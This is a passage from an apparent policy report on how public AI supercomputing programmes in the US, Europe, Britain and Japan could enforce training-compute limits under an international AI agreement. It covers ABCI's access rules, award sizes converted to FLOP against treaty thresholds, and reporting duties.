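As with a NAIRR start-up award, an inspector could repeat one of the flood team's first jobs and use it as a baseline for the rest of the project. Here, though, the team would receive the larger amount of computing time only after it had passed.

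A single check would be easy to defeat, because a team could train flood models in the first month and a language model in the second. Releasing the time in several parts would limit how much a team could misuse. Suppose the flood team has an award of 120,000 GPU-hours. It gets 10,000 in the first month and 22,000 in each of the next five, with a check before each monthly release of 22,000. If it switched to a language model after the first check, it could use at most 22,000 hours before the next one. Under Innovator's rule, it would have received all the remaining 110,000 hours after the first check.

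The extra checks would take staff time. Forty projects with five checks each would require 200 checks in six months, too many for inspectors to rerun a job every time. They could instead check the usage records for every project and rerun jobs chosen at random. Delays would be a bigger problem for researchers, who have to use their hours within a fixed period. A team could continue at a reduced rate while it waited, or have the lost days added to the end of its period.

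The first release would also have to be smaller under a strict agreement, because 10,000 GPU-hours on Isambard-AI can exceed the 10^22 FLOP at which the draft by Scher and colleagues requires approval. About 1,000 GPU-hours would stay below that threshold. The largest awards would need the most checks, so an agreement could not copy the AI Open Access call, which had no trial.

Because BriCS and UKRI are separate, BriCS could measure how much computing time a project had used and UKRI could release the next part, while an international inspector held a veto. The staff in Bristol, who know the researchers and want their projects to succeed, could then not waive a check as a favour.

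Staged release might work best for a single long training run. The team would hand over a saved copy of the model at each stage, and the inspector could see whether it predicted river levels or produced text. To check that the team had not prepared a harmless model just for the inspection, the inspector could restart training from one saved copy, run it for a few hours, and compare the result with the copy saved at the same point in the original run.

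## Japan's ABCI: paid access and discounts for open development

Users of Japan's ABCI normally buy their computing time. The American, European and British programmes give most of theirs away, so they need reviewers, queues or lotteries to choose among applicants. AIST, the national institute that owns ABCI, admits organisations by contract, and an organisation that meets the conditions and can pay does not usually have to compete on scientific merit. An inspector under an AI agreement would find good records of who bought how much computing, but few independent assessments of what it was for.

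### From application to contract

Since April 2024, users have contracted with AIST Solutions, a company that AIST owns. The November 2024 user agreement (ABCI, 2024) allows access for companies registered in Japan, universities, public bodies, non-profit organisations and other approved groups with their main office in the country. It sets no limit on a company's size, so the Japanese subsidiary of a foreign AI company could qualify under its terms. ABCI (2026) announced a further revision from 23 March 2026, which may have changed some clauses.

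Suppose a hydrology group at a Japanese university wants 8,000 GPU-hours, as the American flood group did. Its professor fills in a form with the project's title and purpose, and every member's employer and other affiliations. The description must make the actual use clear, but the group may leave out confidential details of its intellectual property unless the operator has a special need for them.

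AIST Solutions then checks eleven conditions. The purpose must be research, development, evaluation or training people for such work. The university must be able to pay, and the project must not threaten public welfare or the national interest. If the company accepts the application, its notice creates the contract.

None of the conditions involves comparing the project with others. AIST Solutions may question the professor and ask third parties for their opinion, but it doesn't have to. The public-interest condition is broad enough to justify refusing a dangerous training run, but someone at the company would first have to recognise the danger from a short description.

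### Paying in points

Customers pay in advance with ABCI points, which they buy in lots of 1,000. In fiscal 2024 ABCI charged 220 yen per point. The discounted rate for reserving an eight-GPU node is 270 points a day. The flood group's 8,000 GPU-hours would take 42 node-days:

42 × 270 = 11,340 points

It would have to buy 12,000 points, which would cost 2.64 million yen (about $17,000) at the 2024 price. The points it used would cost roughly $2 per GPU-hour.

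A group can no longer use the machine once its points run out, whereas CloudBank's spending alerts may not cut off use. Points normally expire on 30 March each year, and AIST Solutions does not refund them.

Points may also be a better guide to training compute than GPU-hours. In fiscal 2024, ABCI charged five times as much for a node with eight A100s as for an older node with four V100s, to reflect the difference in performance. *ABCI 3.0* (Takano, Takizawa and colleagues, 2024) gives specifications for the two systems which imply that the newer node's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic was about 4.9 times the older node's. Each point could therefore buy a similar amount of training compute on either kind of node. As with cloud credits, inspectors would still need an itemised bill, partly because the rates for reserved time differ from those for ordinary jobs.

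### Scarcity and job limits

ABCI 3.0 has 766 nodes with eight H200s each. In a year they could supply

6,128 × 8,760 hours ≈ 53.7 million GPU-hours,

slightly more than Isambard-AI. Even so, the price has not kept demand within this capacity. In October 2025 ABCI (2025) closed point sales for the fiscal year because requests threatened to exceed what the machine could deliver. The next year ABCI (2026) let continuing users in first, on 30 April, and limited how many extra points they could request. According to the headlines of ABCI (2026), applications for new groups opened on 30 June, and a notice ending the year's point sales followed on 30 October. A new group that arrived in November would probably have had to wait until spring, however much it could pay.

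According to Takano and colleagues, ABCI also limits the number of nodes per job, the product of nodes and running time, and the length of a reservation. If the second limit were 1,000 node-hours, for example, a job could use 10 nodes for 100 hours or 100 nodes for 10 hours. They wrote that ABCI 3.0 would relax all three limits for more demanding research, but gave no figures.

These limits are meant to keep waiting times short, and a long training run can still continue across several jobs. A treaty limit would have to cover the whole project, which a cap on the project's points could do.

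### The tests for the discount

ABCI offers a lower price for what it calls development acceleration use. ABCI's *Development Acceleration Use* sets three tests for fiscal 2025:

1. The project must serve one of six purposes connected with cutting-edge AI. These include developing or tuning models, preparing training data, applying AI in other fields and training specialists.
2. The organisation must agree to make public its name, the person responsible, and the project's theme, purpose and outline. It must also accept the publication of a results report each year.
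3. The user must be a university, public body or non-profit organisation in Japan, or the work must belong to a project with public research funding whose outline can also be public.

The flood group would pass all three tests, since applying AI to river forecasts is one of the accepted purposes. A small flood-forecasting company would find it harder. In fiscal 2024 it could have passed the third test by proving it was a genuinely small or medium-sized business, but the 2025 rules removed this option. It now needs a publicly funded project, with a copy of the contract or award notice as proof. Startups have priority access to ABCI, but being a startup isn't enough to qualify for the discount.

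The results report is due by 30 April, within a month of the end of the fiscal year. ABCI publishes a version of it with the names of the organisation and the person responsible. Users must also tell ABCI in advance about conference presentations and press releases, even if they pay the standard price.

More than 60 projects were active in the discounted class as of May 2025, according to *AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure 3.0 (ABCI 3.0)*. An inspector could read that many public reports in a few days. But anyone with something to hide could avoid the report by paying the standard price. An agreement would have to make basic declarations compulsory at both prices, and the discount could reward users who disclosed more, for example by publishing their code and training data.

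### Long reservations for language models

ABCI's ordinary job limits were a serious obstacle to building large language models, so AIST started a programme to support this work in August 2023. In one of its calls, ABCI let selected teams reserve between 30 and 80 nodes, or 240 to 640 A100s, for up to 60 days. Eighty nodes was two-thirds of ABCI's A100 nodes at the time. A committee reviewed the proposals, which makes this one of the few routes with something like a scientific competition, though the winners still had to buy their points.

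One of the teams came from LLM-jp, an open research group that the National Institute of Informatics (NII) organises. By December 2024 it had more than 1,900 participants from universities, companies and research institutes. NII's *A Fully Open Large Language Model with Approximately 172 Billion Parameters* explains that the group used its time on ABCI to trial a 175-billion-parameter model. It then used other machines to train the 172-billion-parameter model that it released.

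The size of the released model helps to explain the move. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. The model trained on about 2.1 trillion tokens:

6 × 172 × 10^9 × 2.1 × 10^12 ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

At 40% utilisation, 640 A100s could perform about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in 60 days, less than a fifth of that. The reservation gave enough time to test the software and training settings at full scale, but not to finish training the model.

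LLM-jp processed the first 0.4 trillion tokens on Google's cloud, with support from the economy ministry. It processed the rest on machines of SAKURA Internet, a Japanese cloud company, with a grant from the education ministry. An inspector who checked only AIST's invoices would have found the trial but not the training of the finished model. Google's records would have shown about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. That is below the level at which the draft by Scher and colleagues bans training, but the finished model's total is above it.

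LLM-jp would, however, be unusually easy to inspect. It released its training data and saved a copy of the model every 1,000 steps of its 292,812-step training run. By the same estimate, repeating the training from one copy to the next would take about 7.4 × 10^21 FLOP, or 5,300 H100 GPU-hours. Few inspectors would have enough compute to repeat many of these intervals, but the group would not know in advance which ones inspectors would choose.

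AIST has since planned something larger. ABCI's *Advance Notice* (2026) describes a programme for "Frontier AI models", with advanced reasoning and general-purpose abilities. Customers in the discounted class who reserve at least 32 nodes for at least 90 days pay 15% less, or 229.5 points per node per day. The smallest reservation would therefore cost

32 × 90 × 229.5 = 660,960 points,

or about 145 million yen at the 2024 price. The conditions concern the size and length of the reservation, and the notice does not mention any safety test for the finished model. Japan would be offering its best price for the kind of work that an agreement is most likely to restrict.

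### Foreign users and export control

ABCI users must be residents of Japan, unless AIST Solutions makes an exception within the limits of export-control law. Resident status depends only partly on nationality. A foreign researcher who works at an office in Japan, or who has been in the country for six months, normally counts as a resident, while a Japanese researcher who goes abroad for two years does not. Someone with a second post at a foreign organisation counts as a non-resident even if they live in Japan. An overseas student who is likely to go home for the summer may also count as a non-resident.

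Non-residents need an additional check. They use the English form in the ABCI (2023) agreement to state which country their organisation is in, whether it has developed weapons of mass destruction and whether it is linked to the armed forces. They also state whether they will use ABCI for any military purpose or for listed activities such as making nuclear fuel. When a group renews its contract, AIST Solutions reviews its non-resident members again, separately from the rest of the group.

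The University of Tokyo's *Eligibility for use* shows how another Japanese centre complies with the same law, the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. The university verifies non-residents before deciding whether to admit them, and requires extra documents from foreigners who live in Japan. It is stricter than ABCI with companies, whose employees generally need a committee's approval, a contract to collaborate with an eligible institution, or a publicly funded academic project. A company can use ABCI by signing the user agreement and paying the standard price.

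Like Discoverer's civilian-use rule, these checks would not stop a domestic company from training a very large chatbot. An inspector could still use the list of second employers to see where a trained model might go. ABCI makes users responsible for obeying the law when they export results.

### Monitoring and breaches

The agreement prohibits any use outside the purpose stated in the application, so a student in the flood group who secretly trained a language model would clearly break it. It also bans writing computer viruses, breaking into networks, committing illegal acts and doing anything else AIST Solutions considers unsuitable for an ABCI user. It has no rule on the size or abilities of a model.

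Three kinds of operating record could help to detect a breach:

| Record | Contents | Possible use to an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| File information | File sizes and dates | Finding files large enough to be a trained model |
| Use information | Resources used and types of program | Comparing the jobs with the application |
| Performance information | How busy the processors and memory were | Separating real work from idle reserved time |

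AIST and AIST Solutions collect these records to run the machine efficiently and improve its service. They can also check customers' use for billing and administration, and AIST Solutions can require customers to report on their use. Neither is obliged to look for undeclared purposes.

The rules for users' own files are much stricter. Staff may not look at programs, data or results without the customer's consent, unless running the service requires it or a court or government body lawfully demands it. AIST Solutions must tell the customer about such a demand, but the customer agreement does not specify when. A dishonest group might therefore learn of an inspection before anyone had copied its files. An AI agreement would need to delay this notice briefly and give the Japanese authorities a way to pass the evidence to foreign inspectors.

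Once AIST Solutions has found a breach, it can end the contract immediately without warning and publicly announce the termination. It can also suspend a customer for administrative reasons without explaining them. Because points are not refundable, a customer who had just paid for the smallest frontier reservation could lose about 145 million yen. This is a heavier penalty than losing a free award, at least for a company that still wants the computing time.

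However, AIST Solutions deletes a former customer's stored files at the end of the September after the contract ends, unless the customer asks it to keep them. Inspectors would therefore have six months to examine files from a contract that ends on 30 March.

### What payment would add to an agreement

Payment creates records outside the computing centre. The flood group's university would have a contract, an invoice and a bank transfer to compare with the operator's usage records, and little reason to accept a false bill. This check is weaker when the state funds both the operator and the customer. Public money built ABCI and often pays its customers' fees, and AIST, which owns the machine, also uses it.

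But AIST Solutions sells the points, so it has a financial interest in accepting large training runs. This conflict of interest is probably mild for now, because the points sell out anyway and refusing one customer would cost the company little. It would matter more if ABCI had spare capacity.

The simplest improvement would be to use the existing right to consult third parties. Japan could require AIST Solutions to consult an independent reviewer about any customer whose points, totalled across all its groups, would buy more training compute than a set limit. Smaller customers could keep the present procedure. The agreement already lets AIST Solutions change the terms for existing customers with 30 days' notice, so Japan would not have to wait for current contracts to expire.

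## Award sizes measured against treaty thresholds

A limit on the training compute that ABCI's customers can buy would have to be set in FLOP, like the thresholds in laws and draft agreements, but the programmes measure their awards in GPU-hours, node-hours or points. Converted to FLOP, EuroHPC's smallest award is just below the level at which the draft by Scher and colleagues requires approval, while the largest European and British awards exceed the level at which it bans training. None of these awards is much more than 1% of the compute used in the largest training runs of 2025.

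### The awards in FLOP

The table uses the same conversion as for the flood group's award, with 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation. An A100 has a peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s at this precision, so it supplies about 4.5 × 10^17 FLOP per GPU-hour, while an H100 supplies about 1.4 × 10^18. Isambard-AI's GH200s and ABCI's H200s have nearly the same peak as the H100, so they share its column. A dash means the machine has no A100s.

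| Programme and award | GPU-hours | FLOP on A100s | FLOP on H100-class chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR, sample full request | 50,000 | 2.2 × 10^22 | 7.1 × 10^22 |
| EuroHPC, Playground | 5,000 | 2.2 × 10^21 | 7.1 × 10^21 |
| EuroHPC, Fast Lane maximum | 50,000 | 2.2 × 10^22 | 7.1 × 10^22 |
| EuroHPC, AI for Science maximum | About 350,000 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| EuroHPC, Large Scale maximum in 2025 | 2.4 million | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 |
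| EuroHPC, Large Scale, 12 months on MareNostrum 5 | 4.07 million | – | 5.8 × 10^24 |
| UK, Gateway maximum | 10,000 | – | 1.4 × 10^22 |
| UK, Rapid Access maximum | 20,000 | – | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| UK, Innovator maximum | 150,000 | – | 2.1 × 10^23 |
| UK, AI Open Access maximum | 1.4 million | – | 2.0 × 10^24 |
| ABCI, smallest frontier reservation | 552,960 | – | 7.9 × 10^23 |

NAIRR publishes no maximum for full requests, so its row uses the sample request for 50,000 GPU-hours. The MareNostrum 5 figure comes from Granted's copy of the call, and EuroHPC JU has closed that machine to new projects for now. ABCI's row is a minimum. A customer who reserved 41 nodes instead of 32 for 90 days would exceed 10^24 FLOP.

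IT4Innovations' *Get access* web page gives the range for EuroHPC's research-mode awards as 20,000 to 90,000 GPU-hours, but the same centre's slides give those numbers in node-hours. The table uses node-hours because EuroHPC JU's call also lists its machines' resources in that unit. If the web page were right, the largest research award would supply only 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP on H100s, about a quarter of the amount calculated from node-hours.

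Awards for general scientific computing can also be large. IT4Innovations lists a maximum of 220,000 node-hours on the GPU part of JUPITER. With four chips per node, that is 880,000 GPU-hours, or about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP if a project used all of them for training. A size rule that applied only to the AI access modes would not cover such a project.

The assumed utilisation matters most near a threshold. A team with a Playground award on H100s would pass 10^22 FLOP if it reached 56% utilisation instead of 40%. Every figure in the H100 column would be 2.5 times as high with the 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation that Scher and colleagues assume.

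### How much depends on the threshold

The next table gives the H100 GPU-hours needed to reach each threshold, at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic.

| Training compute | What it marks | H100 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Approval and monitoring in the draft by Scher and colleagues | 7,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban in the same draft | 700,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk in the EU's AI Act | 7 million |
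| 10^26 FLOP | Frontier models in California's 2025 AI safety law | 70 million |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | The largest training runs of 2025 | 350 million |

With a threshold of 10^22 FLOP, almost every award in the first table would need an inspector's approval. Only Playground stays below that threshold on H100s. At 10^24 FLOP, inspectors could leave most projects alone but would have to prevent the largest European and British awards from being used to train a single model. No ordinary award reaches 10^25 FLOP. The AI Act imposes duties at that threshold but doesn't ban training above it, so a European university could train a larger model if it met those duties.

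Britain's largest AI Open Access award is twice the compute limit in the strictest draft treaty, but 0.4% of the compute used in a frontier training run. An official who calls an award "small" or "safe" therefore needs to name the threshold they are using.

Later runs may have been larger than the frontier figure, but Scher and colleagues note that public data supports confident estimates for only some models. They estimate much less training compute for two strong open models of 2025, about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 FLOP for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. A project with a year's maximum award on MareNostrum 5 would have had enough computing to train either, so a public award far smaller than a frontier run can still produce a very capable model.

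Those two models can be used to argue for or against the limit. Anyone can already download a model trained with more compute than Britain's largest award could supply, so banning a British university from using that award may seem to prevent little. The draft sets its limit low because of uncertainty and algorithmic progress, which are still good reasons to review the largest awards closely. They are weaker reasons to ban a flood model of the same size, because it has no general abilities to improve.

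One competition went well beyond the ordinary size bands. EuroHPC JU (2026) offered the winner of its Frontier AI Grand Challenge up to 2.5% of all EuroHPC computing capacity for a year. If that means 2.5% of the 30,324 GPUs running in January 2026, the prize is

0.025 × 30,324 × 8,760 ≈ 6.6 million GPU-hours.

The prize would supply 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP on A100s or 9.5 × 10^24 on H100s, the latter slightly below the AI Act's threshold. With the 27,104 GPUs that EuroHPC JU was about to add, it could supply 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP on H100s. An agreement would have to cover prizes and special calls as well as the standard modes.

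### A whole machine in a year

A programme can cap every award and still own a machine that could train a very large model. The figures in the table are calculated as if one project had every chip for a year at 40% utilisation. They are upper limits, because machines stop for maintenance and run many other kinds of work.

| Machine | AI chips | FLOP in a year | Share of a 5 × 10^26 run |
|---|---|---|---|
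| Vista, Texas | 608 | 7.6 × 10^24 | 1.5% |
| Zenith, Cambridge (estimated size) | 1,150 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 7% |
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | 5,448 | 6.8 × 10^25 | 14% |
| ABCI 3.0, Japan | 6,128 | 7.6 × 10^25 | 15% |
| Horizon, Texas | 4,000 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 25% |
| JUPITER, Germany | About 24,000 | 3.0 × 10^26 | 60% |
| Large EU gigafactory at full size | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 1.2 × 10^27 | 250% |

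Zenith and Horizon have newer chips, each with a peak of about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so Horizon can outperform ABCI with fewer chips.

Isambard-AI could supply 68 awards of 700,000 GPU-hours in a year, each just under 10^24 FLOP. A single project using the whole machine would pass 10^24 FLOP in less than five and a half days. A cap on award size would prevent this only if nobody could grant an exception.

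The 30,324 GPUs at the AI Factories are equivalent to 0.15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, a count by the research group Epoch AI that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. This small share is not very reassuring, because an agreement limits individual training runs, and JUPITER alone has enough chips for a large one.

A second limit could apply to the number of chips that a project uses at once. If inspectors read the usage records every 30 days, the number of H100s that could just reach 10^24 FLOP between two readings is

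10^24 ÷ (30 × 86,400 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 975.

With 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, the number of chips falls to about 390. A limit at that level would hardly affect most research, and the scheduler could enforce it automatically. The largest simulations would need an exception, which inspectors could tie to the simulation software. A team could still train the same model within the limit over several months, so inspectors would also have to keep a running total of each team's computing use.

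### Several awards for one model

Splitting a project is the easiest way around a size rule. The UK government's AI Open Access call did not limit how many applications one organisation could submit. Two departments of a university could each have asked for 700,000 GPU-hours and trained the same model one after the other. Together they would have reached 2 × 10^24 FLOP, although neither award would have passed 10^24. Small companies did have to choose between this call and the government's separate Sovereign AI offer, so they could not receive awards from both.

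Adding up all the compute a university receives would catch the two departments, but also many innocent projects. At a large university, 71 unrelated Gateway projects on Isambard-AI could together use 10^24 FLOP without producing a large model. The total for an organisation or team is therefore useful only as a reason to ask questions. The limit should apply to each model, counting the FLOP from all its awards.

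Each award record would have to name the model. When a team finished an award, the computing centre could take a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, of the model's last saved copy. If the next project started from a file with the same fingerprint, its computing total would continue from the previous project's total. A dishonest team could change one weight to get a new fingerprint, so inspectors would need to compare the weights directly in suspicious cases.

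The total would also have to include computing from outside the programme. LLM-jp tested its model on ABCI but trained the released version on two commercial clouds, and a British startup may be eligible for both the UK programme and some EuroHPC machines. National programmes could send their totals to a shared register, as long as they all use the same name for the model. Rented chips would be harder to include, because an applicant could leave them off the form. The award could carry a condition voiding the licence if inspectors later found undeclared training elsewhere.

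Teams can also train parts of a model separately and combine them at the end. The combined model's total should then include the compute used to train every part. A similar rule could cover a small model trained on a large one's answers, by adding the operations used to produce those answers to the small model's total. This would be a minimum, since the answers also contain some of what the large model learned in its own training.

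### Further training of an open model

A research group that builds on gpt-oss-120B starts with a model that took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Using a full Fast Lane award on H100s would add 7 × 10^22 FLOP, or 1.4%. The award record would show only this addition, so an inspector who relied on it alone would think the group had trained a rather small model.

That extra 1.4% can still change a model considerably. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter and token, a Fast Lane award could train an existing model with 70 billion parameters on

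7.1 × 10^22 ÷ (6 × 70 × 10^9) ≈ 170 billion tokens,

or the text of roughly 1.7 million books at 100,000 tokens each. That is enough to teach the model a new language or a great deal about a specialised field, including fields that an agreement may want to restrict.

Neither simple way of counting this work is satisfactory. If inspectors count only the new training, a group can get a near-frontier model with a medium-sized award. If they also count the original training, any further training of gpt-oss-120B breaks a 10^24 limit, even ten minutes on one chip. Nobody could enforce such a ban, and it would stop a hospital from adapting the model to its own records.

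The draft by Scher and colleagues avoids both problems with a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of older models. That is about 70,000 GPU-hours on H100s, so a Fast Lane project would need approval but stay legal, while the largest Innovator award could exceed the limit. Setting the limit as a percentage of a model's original compute would be worse, because the strongest models would get the largest allowance.

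The separate limit works only if applicants name the model they start from. It should apply to the total of all later training, because otherwise groups could take turns adding just under 10^23 FLOP each. Inspectors could also set a lower limit for models that do well on tests of dangerous abilities, since the compute used to train the original model is a poor guide to those abilities.

A limit on training would also miss the computing used to run a model. Scher and colleagues see early signs, beginning with OpenAI's o-series, that models may gain abilities from more computing at the time of use. They warn that an innovation that used this computing, or further training, much more effectively would be a major risk to their agreement. Even a project that trained no models could then matter, and inspectors would have to consider how capable its model is when run on thousands of chips.

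### Faster chips and lower precision

A cap set in GPU-hours permits more computation each time a programme buys faster chips. The table shows how much computation a cap of 50,000 GPU-hours would permit on four generations of Nvidia hardware that NAIRR's providers have or that NSF has paid for, again assuming 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation.

| Chip | Example | FLOP from 50,000 GPU-hours | GPU-hours to reach 10^22 FLOP |
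|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | Bridges-2, Expanse | 9.0 × 10^21 | 56,000 |
| A100 | Delta | 2.2 × 10^22 | 22,000 |
| H100 | Expanse AI | 7.1 × 10^22 | 7,000 |
| Blackwell | Horizon | 1.8 × 10^23 | 2,800 |

The newest chip supplies 20 times as much training compute per hour as the oldest. The award would stay below the draft's approval threshold on V100s but reach 18 times that threshold on Blackwell chips.

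Europe and Britain are also upgrading their public supercomputers. Axner (2026) lists AI upgrades in procurement for MareNostrum 5, Leonardo, LUMI and MeluXina. UKRI kept Gateway's limit at 10,000 GPU-hours when Zenith replaced Dawn. That limit allows about 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP on Zenith's AMD chips, compared with 1.4 × 10^22 on Isambard-AI.

The contest that gave four startups time on LUMI and Leonardo shows how much the machine matters. Each winner's 2 million GPU-hours would supply about 9 × 10^23 FLOP on Leonardo's A100s, just under the draft's ban. On LUMI's AMD chips, which have a peak of 383 trillion FLOP/s, it is 1.1 × 10^24, just over. According to Data Phoenix, entrants had to propose a language model with at least 30 billion parameters. The smallest such model needed far less computing than the prize. With 20 tokens per parameter, a common choice, it would take

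6 × 30 × 10^9 × 600 × 10^9 ≈ 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

Lower precision has the same effect as a faster chip. A customer with ABCI's smallest frontier reservation could go from 7.9 × 10^23 to 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, if utilisation stayed the same. The price and the GPU-hours billed would not change.

Limits in FLOP solve most of this, provided that an 8-bit operation counts as a full operation, as it does in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Koopmanschap and Barten mention another unit, total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 the result is the same in both formats:

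989 × 16 = 1,978 × 8 ≈ 15,800

This unit is convenient for registering chips, because an owner can't change the rating by choosing another number format, but it is too lenient for limiting training. If a team can train nearly as good a model with 8-bit operations, it gets almost twice as much training from the same chip-hours, and the unit would not show the increase.

Programmes could still award GPU-hours, a unit researchers and schedulers already use. The inspectorate would publish a factor for converting each chip's GPU-hours to FLOP, and would add factors for new chips before machines using them opened. A cautious factor would assume the chip's highest practical speed, even if most users never reach it. At full 8-bit speed, a Playground award on H100s would count as 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, five times the figure in the first table, and would need approval under the strictest draft. Users could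 ask for a lower factor if the machine's measurements showed that their jobs ran more slowly. This would spare many small projects a review without relying on users' estimates.

### Better algorithms

Limits in FLOP do not solve the problem of better training methods. If computing needs kept falling threefold each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, a Fast Lane award on H100s could produce what now takes 10^24 FLOP in about 2.4 years:

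7.1 × 10^22 × 3^2.4 ≈ 10^24

A Gateway award on Isambard-AI would get there in just under four years and a Playground award in four and a half. After five years, Britain's largest award could match a 2025 run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. These estimates are rough because the factor of three is an average over past language models, and some improvements may help large runs more than small ones. An agreement that restricted research would also slow the trend, if it worked.

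The obvious answer is to lower the thresholds by the same factor every year. This would soon affect very small projects. After four years, the approval threshold would fall from 10^22 to

10^22 ÷ 3^4 ≈ 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP,

or fewer than 90 GPU-hours on an H100. Training the flood model just once takes 1.4 × 10^20, so the group would need permission for a single experiment, even if it still used the methods of the first year.

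Lower thresholds would also make enforcement harder, but mainly outside the public programmes. Koopmanschap and Barten expect monitoring inside known facilities to keep working as thresholds fall, because inspectors can watch each chip individually. Enforcement takes more resources as more users become able to break the rules. A public machine could therefore operate under very low thresholds, but researchers would wait longer for approval, and a secret laboratory too small to detect would escape the rule.

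A better rule for a research tier would set the threshold according to the method. Projects that use only methods on the draft's approved list could keep the original limits, because their operations would achieve no more than before. A project with a new method would get a lower limit until someone had measured the improvement. If the method needed a third of the usual operations, for example, the project's limit would be a third of the original.

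To measure this, the reviewers would train the same model with the old and new methods at several small sizes and compare how much computing each method needs for equal results. They would then have to guess whether the advantage grows at larger sizes, which is the case that matters most. The test could be simpler for specialised models, since a better way to forecast floods, for example, does not need a lower limit unless it also improves general-purpose models.

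## What users must publish and report

Limits that vary with a project's model and training method would work only if inspectors knew what each project had done. Public programmes already make their users disclose some of this, though NAIRR asks for more than EuroHPC JU does in its general conditions.

### What the public can see when a project starts

According to Michael and Middelkoop, NAIRR's public list gives each project's lead researcher, institution, title, abstract and award. Longterm Wiki's *NSF National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, an unofficial copy of the programme's home page from March 2026, shows more than 670 research projects and 67 courses. Its links suggest that anyone can look up an award by its request number.

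Some award titles would help an inspector identify the kind of model involved. *Unlocking AI Research Opportunities with the NSF NAIRR Pilot* (Atkins, Miller and Cuma, 2026) lists the University of Utah's awards, which include "Detecting Misalignment and Ensuring Robustness in LLMs" and a foundation model for diagnosing blood disorders. But it lists another award only as "Research Start-Up", followed by the name of a researcher in medicinal chemistry.

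Publishing how much computing a project receives helps an inspector more than publishing only its title. INCITE (2026), a US programme for very large projects on government supercomputers, publishes each project's machine and node-hours along with a summary. One entry gives 1.3 million node-hours on Aurora, a supercomputer near Chicago, to a project on "foundation models" for drugs that target RNA. Each Aurora node has several GPUs, but even if a node were only as fast as one H100, the award could supply almost 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation. The draft by Scher and colleagues bans training runs of that size. An inspector would therefore want to check this project first, although much of the time may go to simulating molecules.

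ACCESS, NAIRR's sister programme, publishes similar information about awards but keeps requests and reviews confidential. Only the lead researchers, reviewers, ACCESS and computing-centre staff, and NSF may see them, unless the project leader agrees to a wider release. Requests contain the computing estimate and the research plan, so an agreement would have to add inspectors to this group.

Totals for a whole programme are much less useful. Axner reports that EuroHPC JU had awarded about 145 million node-hours to its 2,334 projects by January 2026, an average of 62,000 each. Only some of those nodes have GPUs, so nobody could work out from the average how much training any project did.

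### Reports during and after a project

In its first call, the NAIRR Pilot asked for updates of about two paragraphs after one month and three months. For the later twelve-month projects, Columbia University says the updates are due after one month and six months. Both sets of projects also require a three-page final report. In June 2026, Atkins and colleagues told applicants that the programme still required progress reports.

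The flood group would have little trouble with this, since it would write perhaps four pages in a year. But the schedule would be too slow for a much larger project. About 1,000 H100s can reach 10^24 FLOP in a month, so a team with that many could finish a prohibited run before its first update was due.

According to Granted's copy of the current call, each NAIRR resource provider also records how projects use its machines and shares the data with the programme. NAIRR may pass these data to funding agencies and researchers, usually as totals but "potentially unfiltered". A funder could therefore compare a group's final report with the provider's figures, although the call does not specify whether those figures cover individual jobs.

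ACCESS requires final reports to describe significant deviations from the original plan, which is the most useful reporting requirement for an inspector. If the flood group had dropped satellite images and trained on river gauges instead, the professor would have to explain the change. But a professor who knew about a secret language model would presumably leave it out of the report.

For AI Factories, EuroHPC JU's *FAQs* mention only a report after the award ends, though individual calls can add conditions. The largest awards last a year, so if a company with one trained its model in the first month, EuroHPC JU might have no written account of the training until eleven months later.

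The British duties are harder to establish. The UK government's guidance for the 2026 AI Open Access call does not mention a final report or a duty to publish. UKRI sends the award terms with the offer letter, and users accept its conditions when they log in and start using the machine. UKRI's standard research grant terms refer to reporting outcomes through Researchfish, an online system for recording publications and other results. The University of Bristol's grant for Isambard-AI has similar wording. But AIRR users receive computing time instead of a grant, and Bristol's grant terms exclude AIRR users' research, so neither document proves that they must use Researchfish.

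### Open results and company secrets

NAIRR requires all project results to be "open and publishable". Teams should publish their results in the scientific literature or make them public in some other way, and release what they produce as far as possible. Proposals must include a dissemination plan. The openness requirement applies to startups too, but a project leader who expects a commercial invention can ask the assigned provider whether it can accommodate one. ACCESS is stricter and does not support proprietary or confidential work.

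The first NAIRR call told applicants to leave proprietary information out of their proposals, because staff at several sites would read them. This protects a company's secrets, but the proposal may then lack the details an inspector most wants, such as a new training method.

European companies seem to have more freedom. EuroHPC JU's general conditions require AI Factory users to acknowledge the computing in any related publications, contribute to events that present results, and submit the final report. None of these conditions would require the startup in Tallinn to release its flood model. The FAQs do not mention confidentiality, so what the startup could leave out of its report depends on the call.

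In Britain, freedom of information requests are another way to find out about awards. UKRI may have to release grant information unless an exemption applies, such as the one for commercial interests. A journalist might learn that a company had received 20,000 GPU-hours but be refused a description of its product.

| Programme | Public at award | Reports | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | Lead researcher, institution, title, abstract, resources | After 1 and 6 months, and at the end | Open, with products released as far as possible |
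| ACCESS | Lead researcher, institution, title, abstract, award | Halfway for most projects, and at the end | Published; no proprietary work |
| EuroHPC AI Factories | No general condition in the FAQs | At the end | Acknowledgement in any publications; part in dissemination events |
| UK AI Open Access | Not specified in the call guidance | Terms in the offer letter | Terms in the offer letter |

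ABCI belongs partly in each camp, since it demands public outlines and annual reports only from customers who take its discount for open development.

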